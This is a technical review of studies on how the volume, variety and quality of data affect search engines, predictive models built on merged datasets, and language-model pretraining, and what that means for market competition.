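Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, estimated how much data improve search results and how far better results would change which search engine people use. To estimate the learning curve, they used Bing's internal logs to identify 43,991 queries with no record on Bing in the previous year and followed every search for them over the next year. They measured quality by the click-through rate, here the share of searches in which the user clicked on the top result.

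Comparing popular queries with rare ones would overstate the value of data, because many popular queries are easy to answer. For example, someone who types "facebook.com" wants one page. Following the same query over time avoids this problem, but the people searching may change. Early searchers for a news event may want to read about it, while later ones may only want to check the date. Allcott and colleagues therefore counted only changes in clicks that came from a change in the top result. This approach assumes that more searches improve the click-through rate only by changing which results Bing shows and in what order.

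They fitted the curve

click-through rate = α + β × (n^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where n is the number of earlier searches for the query. If θ is 0, the curve is a straight line, and as θ approaches 1 it becomes logarithmic. The estimate was 0.946, which is close to logarithmic.

If Bing had 4.28 times as many searches, which the researchers treat as roughly Google's volume, its predicted click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%, a gain of 1.29 percentage points. A 4.28-fold increase is about 2.1 doublings, so each doubling adds about 0.6 points. Allowing Bing to learn from related queries raises the total gain only slightly, to 1.49 points.

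This is an average, and the gain varies widely between queries. If Bing instead received 1,000 extra searches on every query, its click-through rate would rise by 1.55 points, mostly because of rare queries. On the fitted curve, these searches would add about 3.3 points for a query that Bing has received ten times and about a thousandth of a point for one that it has received a million times. Multiplying the number of searches on every query by 4.28 would give the rarer query only 33 more searches and a gain of about one point.

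The fitted curve also starts at a click-through rate of about 18%. Bing can apparently handle a new query fairly well using its index, its algorithm and what it has learned from other searches. A smaller engine without these could start much lower, so Bing's curve may not describe such an engine well.

#### From better results to market share

The team studied users' choices in a field experiment on desktop computers in the United States in 2024. They recruited people through the survey platform Prolific, and 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded their use of search engines. The final analysis covers the 1,461 who met further conditions and kept the extension for two months.

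One group of Google users had to choose a default search engine, and only 1.2% switched to Bing. Another group was offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% switched. After the two weeks, these people had to choose again without payment, and 33% of them stayed with Bing. Many had expected Bing to be worse than it was.

A third group was offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days. Among those who accepted, Bing still had 46% of searches two months later. In a follow-up survey of people who had kept using Bing, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

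The extension also made Bing worse for some participants by reversing the order of the ordinary results on each page. They noticed and rated Bing lower. The reversal reduced Bing's market share by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, but the estimate is not statistically significant, and the true effect could be anywhere from zero to about nine points.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results in a model of the desktop market that includes only Google and Bing. The predictions below for Google's share account for the effect of market share on the data each engine collects.

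| Scenario | Google's share |
|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% |
| Bing gets Google's click-and-query data | 88.9% |
| Everyone makes an active choice | 89.1% |
| Everyone knows how good both engines are | 79.7% |
| Active choice and accurate beliefs | 75.7% |
| Active choice, accurate beliefs and shared data | 75.6% |

Sharing data has almost no effect because it improves Bing's results only a little, most Google users would not notice, and users do not seem to respond much to relevance. Mistaken beliefs matter much more. In the model, 34% of users are permanently inattentive, but ending inattention alone barely changes Google's share, since most people think they prefer Google and some inattentive Bing users would switch to it. Ending both inattention and mistaken beliefs raises Bing's share from 11% to 24%.

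The researchers call their analysis of data sharing more speculative than their other findings because it needs strong assumptions. They estimated the curve only on new queries and had to extrapolate to popular ones. How strongly users respond to better results is also uncertain. When the researchers assumed the strongest response within their margin of error, sharing data alone still left Google's share at 88.9%. Under the same assumption, sharing data reduced Google's share from 75.3% to 74.8% when users were attentive and well informed.

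The study has links to both Microsoft and Google. Microsoft supplied the Bing data, and Allcott, Castillo and Musolff previously worked at Microsoft Research. Gentzkow has done litigation consulting for Google and has belonged to a research network funded by Microsoft.

The finding concerns the effect of giving more data to an engine that already has a lot. More data could have a larger effect on a firm like Cliqz, but such a firm would also have to persuade people to try it. If users respond as weakly to quality as they appeared to in the experiment, better data alone would not attract many of them.

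### Why the search studies seem to disagree

The studies tested very different ranges of data, which are easier to compare in doublings.

| Study | What changed | Range in doublings | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiou and Tucker | Months of logs kept by Bing, from 18 to 6 | 1.6 | Traffic from search sites |
| Klein and colleagues | Share of Cliqz's logs, from 0.1% to 100% | 10 | Human ratings, overlap with Google |
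| Allcott and colleagues | Searches per new query on Bing, from 1 to about 3,000 | 11.5 | Clicks on the top result |

Bing's logarithmic curve implies that losing two-thirds of its logs would reduce its click-through rate by about 0.9 percentage points, or less if the old logs were already out of date. Such a small change could be hard to detect in overall web traffic, so Chiou and Tucker's result is compatible with a curve that is still rising.

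The measures also differ in sensitivity. Klein and colleagues found no clear improvement for popular queries when they went from 20% to 100% of Cliqz's data, which is 2.3 doublings. At Bing's rate of improvement, that increase would raise the click-through rate by about 1.4 percentage points, which people rating results on a seven-point scale might not notice. Click-through rates are also imperfect, because someone who reads the answer on the results page may be satisfied without clicking.

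Where two studies used similar measures over similar ranges, they roughly agree. Schäfer and Sapi found that going from one search to 5,000 raised Yahoo's click-through rate by three to five points. Allcott and colleagues compare this with their curve, which predicts a rise of 6.1 points.

The results differ most between the average query and rare queries. Google's advantage looks small in Bing's average gain across all searches, but large when Cliqz tries to answer a query it has rarely seen. The curve for rare queries matters more to an entrant, so shared data that omit those queries to protect privacy would lack the records most likely to help it.

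## Measuring what more kinds of data add

A learning curve shows how a model improves as it is trained on more observations. Developers can also collect more variables for each observation, as the makers of the cassava app did when they asked farmers about fertiliser. An incumbent may therefore be ahead of an entrant with just as many observations because it knows more about each one. To measure these economies of scope in data aggregation, an analyst adds variables or sources and keeps the number of observations fixed.

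Competition authorities often face this question in mergers. *Economies of scope in data aggregation* (Carballa-Smichowski, Duch-Brown and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Google's purchase of Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers. The European Commission worried that combining Fitbit's health data with Google's own consumer data would raise barriers to entry in online advertising.

### Reusing data and combining data

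Economists in the 1980s used "economies of scope" differently, for cases where one firm can make two products more cheaply than two separate firms can, for example because both products need the same machine. Data suit this kind of sharing because several products can use them at once. A navigation company could sell its traffic records to retailers looking for shop sites. The retailers would save the cost of counting cars, but the company's directions would not improve.

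Combining datasets can improve a firm's predictions. A firm can learn little about how customers respond to a price rise from prices or quantities sold alone, but with both it may be able to estimate the response. Aggregation can therefore give an incumbent a better product, in addition to the lower costs it gets from reusing data.

The two gains also support different policies, since reuse is a reason to spread data widely and aggregation is a reason to combine it in large pools. Martens (2025), writing for the think tank Bruegel, says that exclusive control and high transaction costs can block both benefits. He and his co-authors on the scope study add that a large pool does not need a single owner, because many firms could share the right to use it.

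Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues propose a simple test for aggregation. If f(x) is the accuracy of a prediction from dataset x, combining x₁ and x₂ brings economies of scope when

f(x₁ + x₂) > max{f(x₁), f(x₂)}

Suppose a health survey predicts 70% of cases correctly and medicine records predict 64%. Combining them adds something only if the merged data predict more than 70% correctly. If they only reach 70%, a firm with the medicine records would still gain six percentage points by getting the survey, but the survey alone would be just as accurate.

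### Adding variables to Dutch health records

For the October 2023 version of their study, which a journal published in 2025, the researchers linked a Dutch survey panel to the national register of prescribed medicines. The panel has about 7,500 people who answer monthly questionnaires on subjects such as health, work and income. After cleaning, the merged dataset had 807 variables and 22,792 observations.

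The models predicted how people rated their own health, and how much physical or emotional problems had hindered their activities over the past month. The researchers trained each model on a random 5% of the variables, then added another random 5% at a time until it used them all. They ran 48 versions of this test, varying the algorithm, the outcome, the years covered, the random draw and how closely correlated the variables could be.

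The experiment measured accuracy by the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that it finds). A model with 60% precision and 40% recall scores 48, which was about the average in the experiment.

Using 1% more variables raised the score by 0.087% to 0.132%, depending on the statistical specification. If this elasticity were constant, doubling the number of variables would raise the score by about 6% to 10% (a factor of 2^0.087 to 2^0.132), or three to five points for a model with an average score.

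The elasticity was about a quarter lower for hindered activities than for self-rated health, and it varied with the number of variables already in the model. It is also an average across variables, because the researchers added them in random order. A firm that paid for each variable would buy the most useful ones first and gain less from later ones.

The choice of algorithm also mattered a good deal. Random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, scored about 9% higher than logistic regression, a simpler method. The study calls this effect small, but it compares a change in the logarithm of the score with a change in points. On the same scale, switching to a random forest raised the score about as much as having 2.7 times as many variables.

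### Whether each new variable adds more than the last

Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues also report increasing returns to variety until a model uses 69.1% of the variables, the third quartile in their data, and diminishing returns after that. They base this on estimating the elasticity separately for four ranges.

| Range of variables used | Specification 1 | Specification 2 | Specification 3 |
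|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.112 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| Second quarter | 0.117 | 0.114 | 0.130 |
| Third quarter | 0.132 | 0.131 | 0.141 |
| Highest quarter | 0.009 | 0.100 | 0.117 |

The 0.009 is probably a misprint, since the study marks it as highly significant despite a standard error of 0.027. The rise before it is also doubtful. In the first specification, the elasticity rises by 0.020 between the first and third ranges, but the standard error of the third estimate alone is 0.039. In the third specification, the elasticity is highest in the first range.

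The elasticity can rise even while each new variable adds less accuracy than the last. Suppose a model scores 45 with 200 variables and 50 with 500, and the elasticity rises from 0.112 to 0.132. At 200 variables, a 1% increase is two variables, which add about 0.025 points each. At 500, it is five variables, which add about 0.013 points each, or about half as much. The study's graphs show accuracy rising at a decreasing rate, as its authors note.

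The experiment is therefore decent evidence that variety helped, but only weak evidence that its benefits accelerate. Schaefer's work on film ratings gives stronger evidence of acceleration, though only for a firm with very many users.

The results cover one country and two self-reported outcomes. The researchers also tried two outcomes that are more objective, chronic lung disease and prescriptions for respiratory medicine, but the scores fluctuated too much for their regressions to be reliable. A few key variables can predict such outcomes well, so a model's score depends on whether its randomly selected variables include them. The researchers left out models with 10% or less of the variables for the same reason.

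These omissions matter for competition because an entrant may lack one such key variable, and the average effect of hundreds of variables is a poor guide to the effect of that one. The experiment also doesn't show how much the medicine records added to the survey, because the researchers drew variables from both sources together. Someone assessing a merger would need to train a separate model on each firm's data and another on the combined data.

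### When different sources help each other

Combining two datasets is more likely to help if they do not repeat the same information. The Dutch study tested this by removing one variable from every pair whose correlation exceeded a limit. The elasticity was 0.114 with a strict limit of 0.5, but 0.071 with a limit of 0.7 and 0.069 with a limit of 0.9. Adding more variables therefore helped less when some of them partly repeated others.

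Bajari and co-authors (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, found that combining past sales data from several product markets did not make Amazon's sales forecasts more accurate. Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues, who report this result, attribute it to weak complementarity between the markets. For example, a history of umbrella sales may do very little to improve forecasts of next month's demand for toasters, especially if the retailer already has a history of toaster sales.

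Some economists explain the spread of large technology firms into many markets partly by the value of combining data from those markets. Amazon's sales forecasts showed no such benefit, although Amazon could easily combine the data. The benefit could still exist in advertising, where a purchase in one market might reveal something about a customer's interests in another.

*Machine Data* (Calzolari, Cheysson and Rovatti, 2023) is about the data that industrial machines produce, such as readings from electric motors. It uses a simulation to study variety of sources. Each simulated firm had data from only a small part of the range of possible conditions, as a factory might if it ran its motors only in the cold. A simple classifier was then trained on 10 to 300 data points to separate two classes, such as good and defective products.

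For any given number of data points, the classifier made fewer errors when the points came evenly from several firms than when most came from one. Scope here means a wider range of cases, with the same variables recorded for each. An entrant with 300 readings from many small factories could therefore train a more accurate classifier than an incumbent with 300 from its own plant.

In the simulation, by contrast, errors rose as the number of variables increased from two to four. Only one variable determined the correct class, and the others were noise by design. The result shows that useless variables make learning harder when data are scarce, which is compatible with the gains in the Dutch study.

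### Why firms may not pool their data

Even when a combination would predict better, the firms that hold the parts may not agree to combine them. Calzolari and colleagues model a pool in which an aggregator collects data from several producers, analyses them and gives every member the results. Producer i receives

payoff = αᵢη(n) − γᵢnᵢ − Qᵢ

where η(n) is the value of an analysis based on everyone's data, αᵢ is how well the producer can profit from it, γᵢ is its cost of sharing each unit of data, nᵢ is the amount it shares and Qᵢ is its payment to the aggregator. In the paper's running example, two datasets worth 1 each on their own are worth about 2.5 together. The researchers chose this synergy as an illustration and did not estimate it from real factories.

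Suppose that sharing another month of motor readings would cost a factory €8,000 and save it and one other factory €6,000 each. Together they would save €12,000, which is €4,000 more than the cost, but neither would save enough alone to justify sharing the readings. The aggregator can solve this problem by offering each firm a separate contract. It charges a joining fee to firms that benefit a lot and may pay firms that benefit little for their data.

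This works if every firm can see the others' contracts. Many firms would rather keep their contracts secret, because the details could reveal how they make their products. But then no firm can be sure how much data the others will supply, and the pool ends up with too little. The aggregator may also prefer to leave out large firms that can analyse their own data, because it would have to offer them so much to join.

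Competition between the members makes sharing even harder. A factory that shares its readings also lowers its rivals' costs, and the rivals may then cut their prices. In the model, firms share less as competition intensifies, and a free pool eventually collapses. A profit-seeking aggregator does best with firms that compete moderately. It may also collect less data than is best for society, which keeps costs and prices higher and lets the members partly collude.

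A firm that already owns several complementary sources avoids these negotiations. For an entrant that has to assemble the same variety from many small holders, negotiating the contracts may be a bigger obstacle than the cost of the data.

### Adding a market leader's search suggestions

Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, measured how much an outside source of suggestions helped a newcomer to search. A large Chinese technology company had added search suggestions, the phrases that appear as a user types, to its app. It paid the country's leading search engine for candidate suggestions and ranked them alongside its own. For 108 days in 2021, the researchers removed the search engine's candidates for a random half of about 2.4 million users and left the ranking algorithm unchanged.

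Users without the leader's candidates clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often, although they saw almost as many suggestions (about 8.7 at a time in a sample of users, compared with 8.8 for the others). The leader's candidates therefore seem to have been more relevant, rather than just adding to the number of suggestions. The researchers also estimate that a 10% fall in clicks on suggestions reduces clicks on the top search result by 1.85%, which implies a fall of about 0.9% here.

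The loss shrank from 8–9% in the first three weeks to about 4% in the last few, so a short experiment would have made the leader's help look twice as valuable. The loss was also smaller for queries where the company had more of its own search data. Lei and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that relying on the leader had slowed the company's own learning. They tested other explanations, such as users getting used to the change, and found that these did not explain the pattern.

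The leader's candidates reflect both its data and its algorithm, and the researchers could not separate the two. A full test for economies of scope would also compare the mixture with each source alone, but the experiment compares it only with the company's own suggestions. If the leader's suggestions alone would have done as well as the mixture, the company gained from access to a better source, not from combining two.

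The company was also not a typical entrant, since about 100 million people a month used its search suggestions. A start-up with about 100,000 monthly users would take much longer to replace the missing data source.

### When records and variables complement each other

The value of a new variable also depends on how many records a firm has to learn from. Colla Rizzi (2025), in *A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction*, models this with Bayesian regression, which starts from a prior belief about how a variable relates to an outcome and updates it with each record. In the simplest version, the share of the outcome's variation that a firm can predict is

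S / (1 + (1/S − 1)/n)

where n is the number of records and S is the share that the variable would explain if the firm had unlimited records. The table applies the formula to a weak variable and one twice as informative. It is a large-sample approximation, so the first row is only a rough illustration.

| Records | Share predicted if S = 10% | Share predicted if S = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3% | 14.3% |
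| 100 | 9.2% | 19.2% |
| 1,000 | 9.9% | 19.9% |

Going from 10 to 100 records adds 3.9 percentage points with the weaker variable and 4.9 with the stronger one. At this stage, records and information about each person are complements, meaning more of one makes the other more valuable. Going from 100 to 1,000 records adds 0.74 points with the weaker variable and 0.69 with the stronger one, so by then the two are substitutes. In this simple case, they switch from complements to substitutes at about 171 records when S is 10% and 36 when S is 20%.

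A firm with 100 records and the weaker variable would gain ten points from the stronger variable, but less than one point from ten times as many records. More records help the firm learn what its variable can predict, but they cannot raise the limit S.

Colla Rizzi concludes that entrants can eventually compete through better algorithms instead of matching an incumbent's volume of data. But the model uses one quantity for both the number of variables and the sophistication of the technology. A firm can hire engineers to improve its algorithm, while it may have no way to get a variable that only the incumbent records. The conclusion is therefore more convincing when the entrant lacks a good algorithm than when it lacks variables.

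### Separating the two effects in practice

Real datasets often gain more observations of each kind and more kinds of data at the same time. A search engine with more users sees the same queries more often and also sees more kinds of queries. Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues point out that studies of rare searches, including the one at Cliqz, do not separate the two effects. An analyst with access to the data can separate them by training four models. The percentages in this example are invented.

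| | Survey variables | Survey and medicine variables |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people | 60% | 68% |
| 20,000 people | 62% | 71% |

Of the 11 points of improvement, eight come from adding the new variables alone, two come from adding the new people alone, and one appears only when the model has both. Someone who compared only the smallest and largest datasets might wrongly credit variety with all 11 points.

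Merging can also remove rows, because two sources rarely cover the same people. The Dutch researchers had to drop records on mental healthcare, social assistance and disability benefits because too few of the survey's participants appeared in them. An analyst should train and test every version of the model on the same people to avoid confusing the effect of losing rows with the effect of adding variables.

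Checking correlations between pairs of variables can miss redundant ones. If one column is the sum of two uncorrelated columns with equal variance, its correlation with each is only about 0.71. A rule that drops variables correlated above 0.9 would keep the sum, although it adds no new information. It is safer to test whether accuracy on new cases falls when the whole group of variables is removed.

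Noise can make new data look less useful or more useful than they are. Useless columns can hide the value of a good one by making the model harder to train, and an analyst who tries many combinations may find one that looks good by luck. One check is to shuffle the new columns so that each person gets someone else's values. If accuracy stays as high, the new data were not responsible for the improvement.

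### Volume against variety

The Dutch study allows a rough comparison between adding records and adding variables. Models that used data from 2015 to 2019 scored about 2% lower than models that used only 2018 and 2019, even though they had more observations. Doubling the number of variables raised scores by at least 6%. But the extra observations were older answers from the same people, and most answers changed little from year to year, so records from new people might have helped more.

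The evidence suggests that adding a new kind of data helps when it contains information that cannot be inferred from the existing data, as the answers about fertiliser did for the cassava app. But an incumbent gains nothing from variety by itself. The Amazon forecasts suggest that a firm with data on many markets may predict each one only about as well as a specialist with a good history of that market alone.

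## Testing volume, quality and mix in language-model training

A test of language-model data has to vary how much distinct text a firm has, how good it is, and how many subjects and sources it covers, because text has no columns to add or remove. Developers train language models largely on web pages that any firm can download, so the case for a data barrier initially looks weak.

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a short word or part of one) in a huge collection of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of examples. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The computation needed for training, usually called compute, is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens.

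### Changing one property at a time

Two models with the same size and the same compute must process the same number of tokens, so a fair test of volume varies how many of those tokens are unique. One model might read 100 billion unique tokens once, while the other reads 25 billion four times. To test quality, both models would read 100 billion unique tokens, but one model's tokens would come from filtered pages. To test variety, one model's tokens would come from more sources of about the same quality.

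Volume, quality and mix are hard to separate in practice. A strict quality filter also reduces volume and may remove whole subjects, and dropping a source to change the mix also shrinks the collection. Models trained on different data should be tested on the same held-out text or the same questions, because losses on different texts are not comparable.

### What doubling the tokens buys

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more tokens. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and described the results with the formula

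L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is a floor that reflects the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training data.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" concluded that developers should increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. The paper tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla clearly beat Gopher, which used about as much compute but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

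Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from a graph and found that the published constants fitted them badly. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model of Chinchilla's size, it gives these losses:

| Training tokens | Loss | Reduction from doubling the tokens |
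|---|---|---|
| 140 billion | 2.073 | 0.039 |
| 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.017 |
| 14 trillion | 1.931 | 0.007 |

Doubling Chinchilla's training tokens would reduce its loss by less than 1%. A loss of 1.974 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 7.2 equally likely tokens, and doubling the data reduces that to 7.1. Doubling the number of parameters instead would reduce the loss by about as much. Even unlimited text would only reduce the loss to 1.899. The estimated reduction from doubling the data is 0.017, or 0.025 with the original team's constants, so the exact figure is uncertain, but both sets of constants imply diminishing returns.

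Small differences in loss can still matter to users, but the formula does not predict their effect on sales or even on the number of correct answers. It also describes only one collection of text, so it cannot predict the effect of using better text.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter did not meaningfully change under different interpretations of the original models' sizes, which differed by up to 15.2%. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers often train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run, so a firm that wants a cheap product may need more text than the ratio suggests.

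### Repeating scarce text

A firm that runs out of new text can train on its existing text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained over 400 models to test how well this works. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters read 178 billion tokens once, and an identical model read 44 billion tokens four times. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher. By the corrected formula, doubling the amount of fresh text would lower such a model's loss by about 1.7%, so using a quarter of the text raised the loss by less than a third of that amount.

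The researchers express the value of repeated text as an equivalent amount of fresh text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first reading, and R* is about 15. Four readings are worth about 3.7 times the original text, and 16 readings about 10.5 times. The limit is about 16 times, however often the text is repeated, so a firm with 100 billion tokens can get the equivalent of at most about 1.6 trillion from them.

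Training on repeated text takes as much compute as training on new text. With only 100 million tokens, more than halving the loss took around 7,000 times as much compute as a single efficient pass through the text. The researchers say about that much text is available in Basque or Slovenian after filtering one public collection. An entrant can use more compute to make up for having less text, but the compute needed rises rapidly.

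Later work has extended this law. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses it to compare ordinary language models, which write from left to right, with diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in steps. The diffusion models gained more from repeated text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that developers can repeat scarce text many more times if they mix it with plenty of general text. Larger models also learned more from the same limited data, which favours firms that can afford them.

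### Filtering for quality

The main public source of web text is Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that has been growing since 2007. Much of it is menus, advertisements and gibberish. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) released 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text and ran 416 experiments. They fixed the training recipe so that any difference between models of the same size would come from the choice of text.

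On a set of 22 tasks, scored from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect, a model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 27.5 when trained on web pages with basic cleaning. Keeping only the pages with the most links from other pages lowered the score to 26.1. The best filter, a simple classifier that selected pages resembling a set of good examples, raised the score from 27.5 to 30.2.

The examples of good text given to the classifier made a large difference. A model of about 7 billion parameters scored 35.7 when its training text was chosen by a classifier that used Wikipedia as its examples. It scored 41.0 when the classifier used instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in choosing text.

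They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly filtered web text with some code and mathematics added. It answered 64% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% after training on 15 trillion tokens. The scores are close partly because additional text improves a model little at this scale. According to the corrected formula, which was fitted to different text, training on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2.6 trillion would lower loss by only about 0.03.

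In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used a language model to grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a classifier, which takes less computing power to run, to imitate these grades and applied it to 15 trillion tokens. Keeping pages graded 3 or higher left 1.3 trillion tokens. They then trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each. The educational text raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC, a test of school science, from 46% to 57%. Guessing on MMLU scores 25%, so the gain there was from 8 to 12 points above chance.

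Penedo and colleagues also found that removing duplicates can make training data worse. They compared an old snapshot of the web with all the later ones and deleted pages that appeared in both. The 10% of the snapshot that remained was worse than the 90% they had deleted, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages had stayed online and so were deleted as duplicates, while much of the junk was unique. An inventory of two firms' data would normally count distinct records, and that count can be higher for the firm with the worse data.

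*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that classifiers used to filter web text improve test scores mainly by removing bad pages, not because the remaining pages resemble the good examples. Some models trained on filtered web text beat models trained directly on the good examples. An entrant may therefore not need a large private collection of excellent text if it can recognise the worst public text.

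However, a filter that works in one language may fail in another. In the German experiments of *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025), a classifier trained on translated examples from Li and colleagues' project improved results, but one based on the educational grades did no better than leaving the text unfiltered.

### When filtering stops helping

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that with enough compute and limited text, models do best when the data isn't filtered at all. The earlier experiments tested a different situation, so their results don't necessarily conflict with this one. Li and colleagues' starting pools held about 57 times as many tokens as each model would read, so they could discard most pages without running out of fresh text.

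Under the repetition formula, filtering sacrifices more effective volume when a firm can process more tokens. Suppose a firm has a trillion tokens and a filter keeps the best 10%. If it has enough compute to process 400 billion tokens, it can read 400 billion unfiltered tokens once or the filtered 100 billion four times, which is worth about 372 billion fresh tokens. Filtering therefore reduces its effective volume by only 7%. If it has enough compute to process 10 trillion tokens, the unfiltered text is worth about 7.8 trillion fresh tokens, but the filtered text only about 1.6 trillion. Each filtered token would then have to be worth nearly five unfiltered ones for the filter to break even.

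The best dataset depends on the firm's compute. Strict filtering suits an entrant with a small compute budget, and the discarded text is worth more to a rival with a large one. An entrant therefore can't safely copy an incumbent's filter, or use its own experiments to judge what the incumbent's unfiltered archive is worth.

The case for filtering still holds at ordinary training budgets, despite *A Bitter Lesson*. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) trained German-language models with 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Some were trained on a single pass through broad web text, and others on about 3.6 passes through 28 billion tokens of dense, informative text. The researchers favour repeating the denser text, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that this much repetition does almost no harm.

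### Mixing sources

Before these studies, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) varied the age, quality and sources of training text across 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters.

Each year between the pretraining text and the test lowered scores by an average of 0.4 points, a modest effect that persisted even after fine-tuning on text from the same year as the test. A model with only 20 million parameters showed no clear effect, so a small experiment could have missed it. Removing the lowest-quality 9% of a web collection improved answers to questions by 2.5% on average. Removing 54% still improved them by 0.7% on average, but made answers to questions about books 6.7% worse.

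To measure the value of each source, the team trained one model on a collection called the Pile and nine others on versions that each had one kind of source removed. The table shows some of the resulting changes in the models' ability to answer questions.

| Source removed | Share of the Pile | Change on all questions | Change on academic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8% | −5.9% |
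| Books | 7% | −2.7% | −1.6% |
| Biomedical papers | 15% | −1.2% | −1.5% |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1% | +1.2% |
| Academic papers | 13% | +0.2% | +2.2% |

Removing a source also shrank the collection, but size can't explain why removing the books hurt performance more than removing over twice as much code. Specialist text helped most with questions on its own subject. Without the biomedical papers, answers to biomedical questions got 5.8% worse. But Common Crawl helped more with academic questions than academic papers did, probably because it covers so many topics.

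Longpre and colleagues conclude that varied sources matter more than quality or size. Their experiment doesn't fully support this ranking, because they did not vary the three separately in the same test. They also trained only one model for each source they removed, so differences of half a percent could be chance. The results better support their more modest advice to include many sources.

Li and colleagues later found an important exception when they replaced a third of the web text in several collections with Wikipedia, books, research papers, code and answers from question-and-answer sites.

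| Web text | Score alone | Score with other sources |
|---|---|---|
| C4, lightly filtered | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 |
| Li and colleagues' filtered text | 31.1 | 29.9 |

Adding the same sources improved results when the web text was weak but worsened them when it was strong, so some of the apparent benefit of variety is due to quality. However, the tests mostly measured general language understanding, and the researchers added code and mathematics when they wanted a model that could handle those subjects.

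Variety can also make up for a lack of volume. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of an 84-billion-token English training set with Python code and saw no decline on English tasks. When they replaced more than half, performance fell quickly.

### Choosing the proportions

Developers must decide how much of each source to use, but trying every combination on a large model would cost too much. They usually train small models on different mixtures and extrapolate. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes two ways to extend the scaling formula to account for the mixture. In the simpler one, the mixture changes only the floor E, so the best proportions are the same at every scale. In the other, the best proportions can change as the model and dataset grow.

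If a better data mixture lowers the floor on loss, an entrant that finds one gains a lead that rivals can't close by training on more tokens of a worse mixture. But that lead may disappear when rivals train larger models if the best mixture changes with scale.

None of these methods is reliably good yet. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and others in which no method consistently beat sampling the sources uniformly. They attributed this to formulas that ignore how sources affect each other.

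*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) identifies another reason that small tests mislead. Suppose a firm has a billion tokens of medical text and wants to know whether it should make up 10% of a 100-billion-token training run. In the full run, the model will train on each medical page ten times. In a one-billion-token trial, 10% is only 100 million tokens, so no page repeats and the trial overstates how much the medical text will help. The firm can correct this by cutting the medical collection to 10 million tokens for the trial, so that the small model also trains on each page ten times. The researchers found that controlling for repetition fixed the failed predictions across different model sizes and datasets.

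### Measuring diversity at a fixed budget

Diversity is harder to test than volume because researchers disagree about how to measure it. One common measure, distinct-2, is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number. It falls as a collection grows, even if the collection covers more subjects, because common phrases such as "of the" recur. It is therefore suitable only for comparing samples of the same size.

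*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compared training text with text that the open model OLMo wrote by always choosing the most likely next token. The model's text was 56% less diverse by distinct-2, 5% less diverse by one measure based on how similar passages are to each other, and 28% less by another. Because results vary this much by measure, two firms could each choose one that made their own collection look more varied.

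*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) is one of the cleaner tests of data variety, though a tiny one. The researchers trained each model on 100,000 words and varied the number of children whose language data made up the mixture. Across 189 training runs, doubling the number of children improved predictions of new text by about 0.09 bits per word. The estimated gain on the main grammar test was too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero. The number of children explained 67% of the variation in prediction, while a measure of differences in word frequencies explained 93%, so counting sources is a rather crude way to measure variety.

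In *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model*, Estève, Servan and colleagues (2026) trained French models with a fixed amount of compute. They could discard up to 94% of the text without losing performance, whether they chose the remainder for diversity or at random. Random selection's success suggests that much of the original text was surplus. When they fine-tuned only the model's final layer, diverse selection gave scores up to ten points higher on some tasks.

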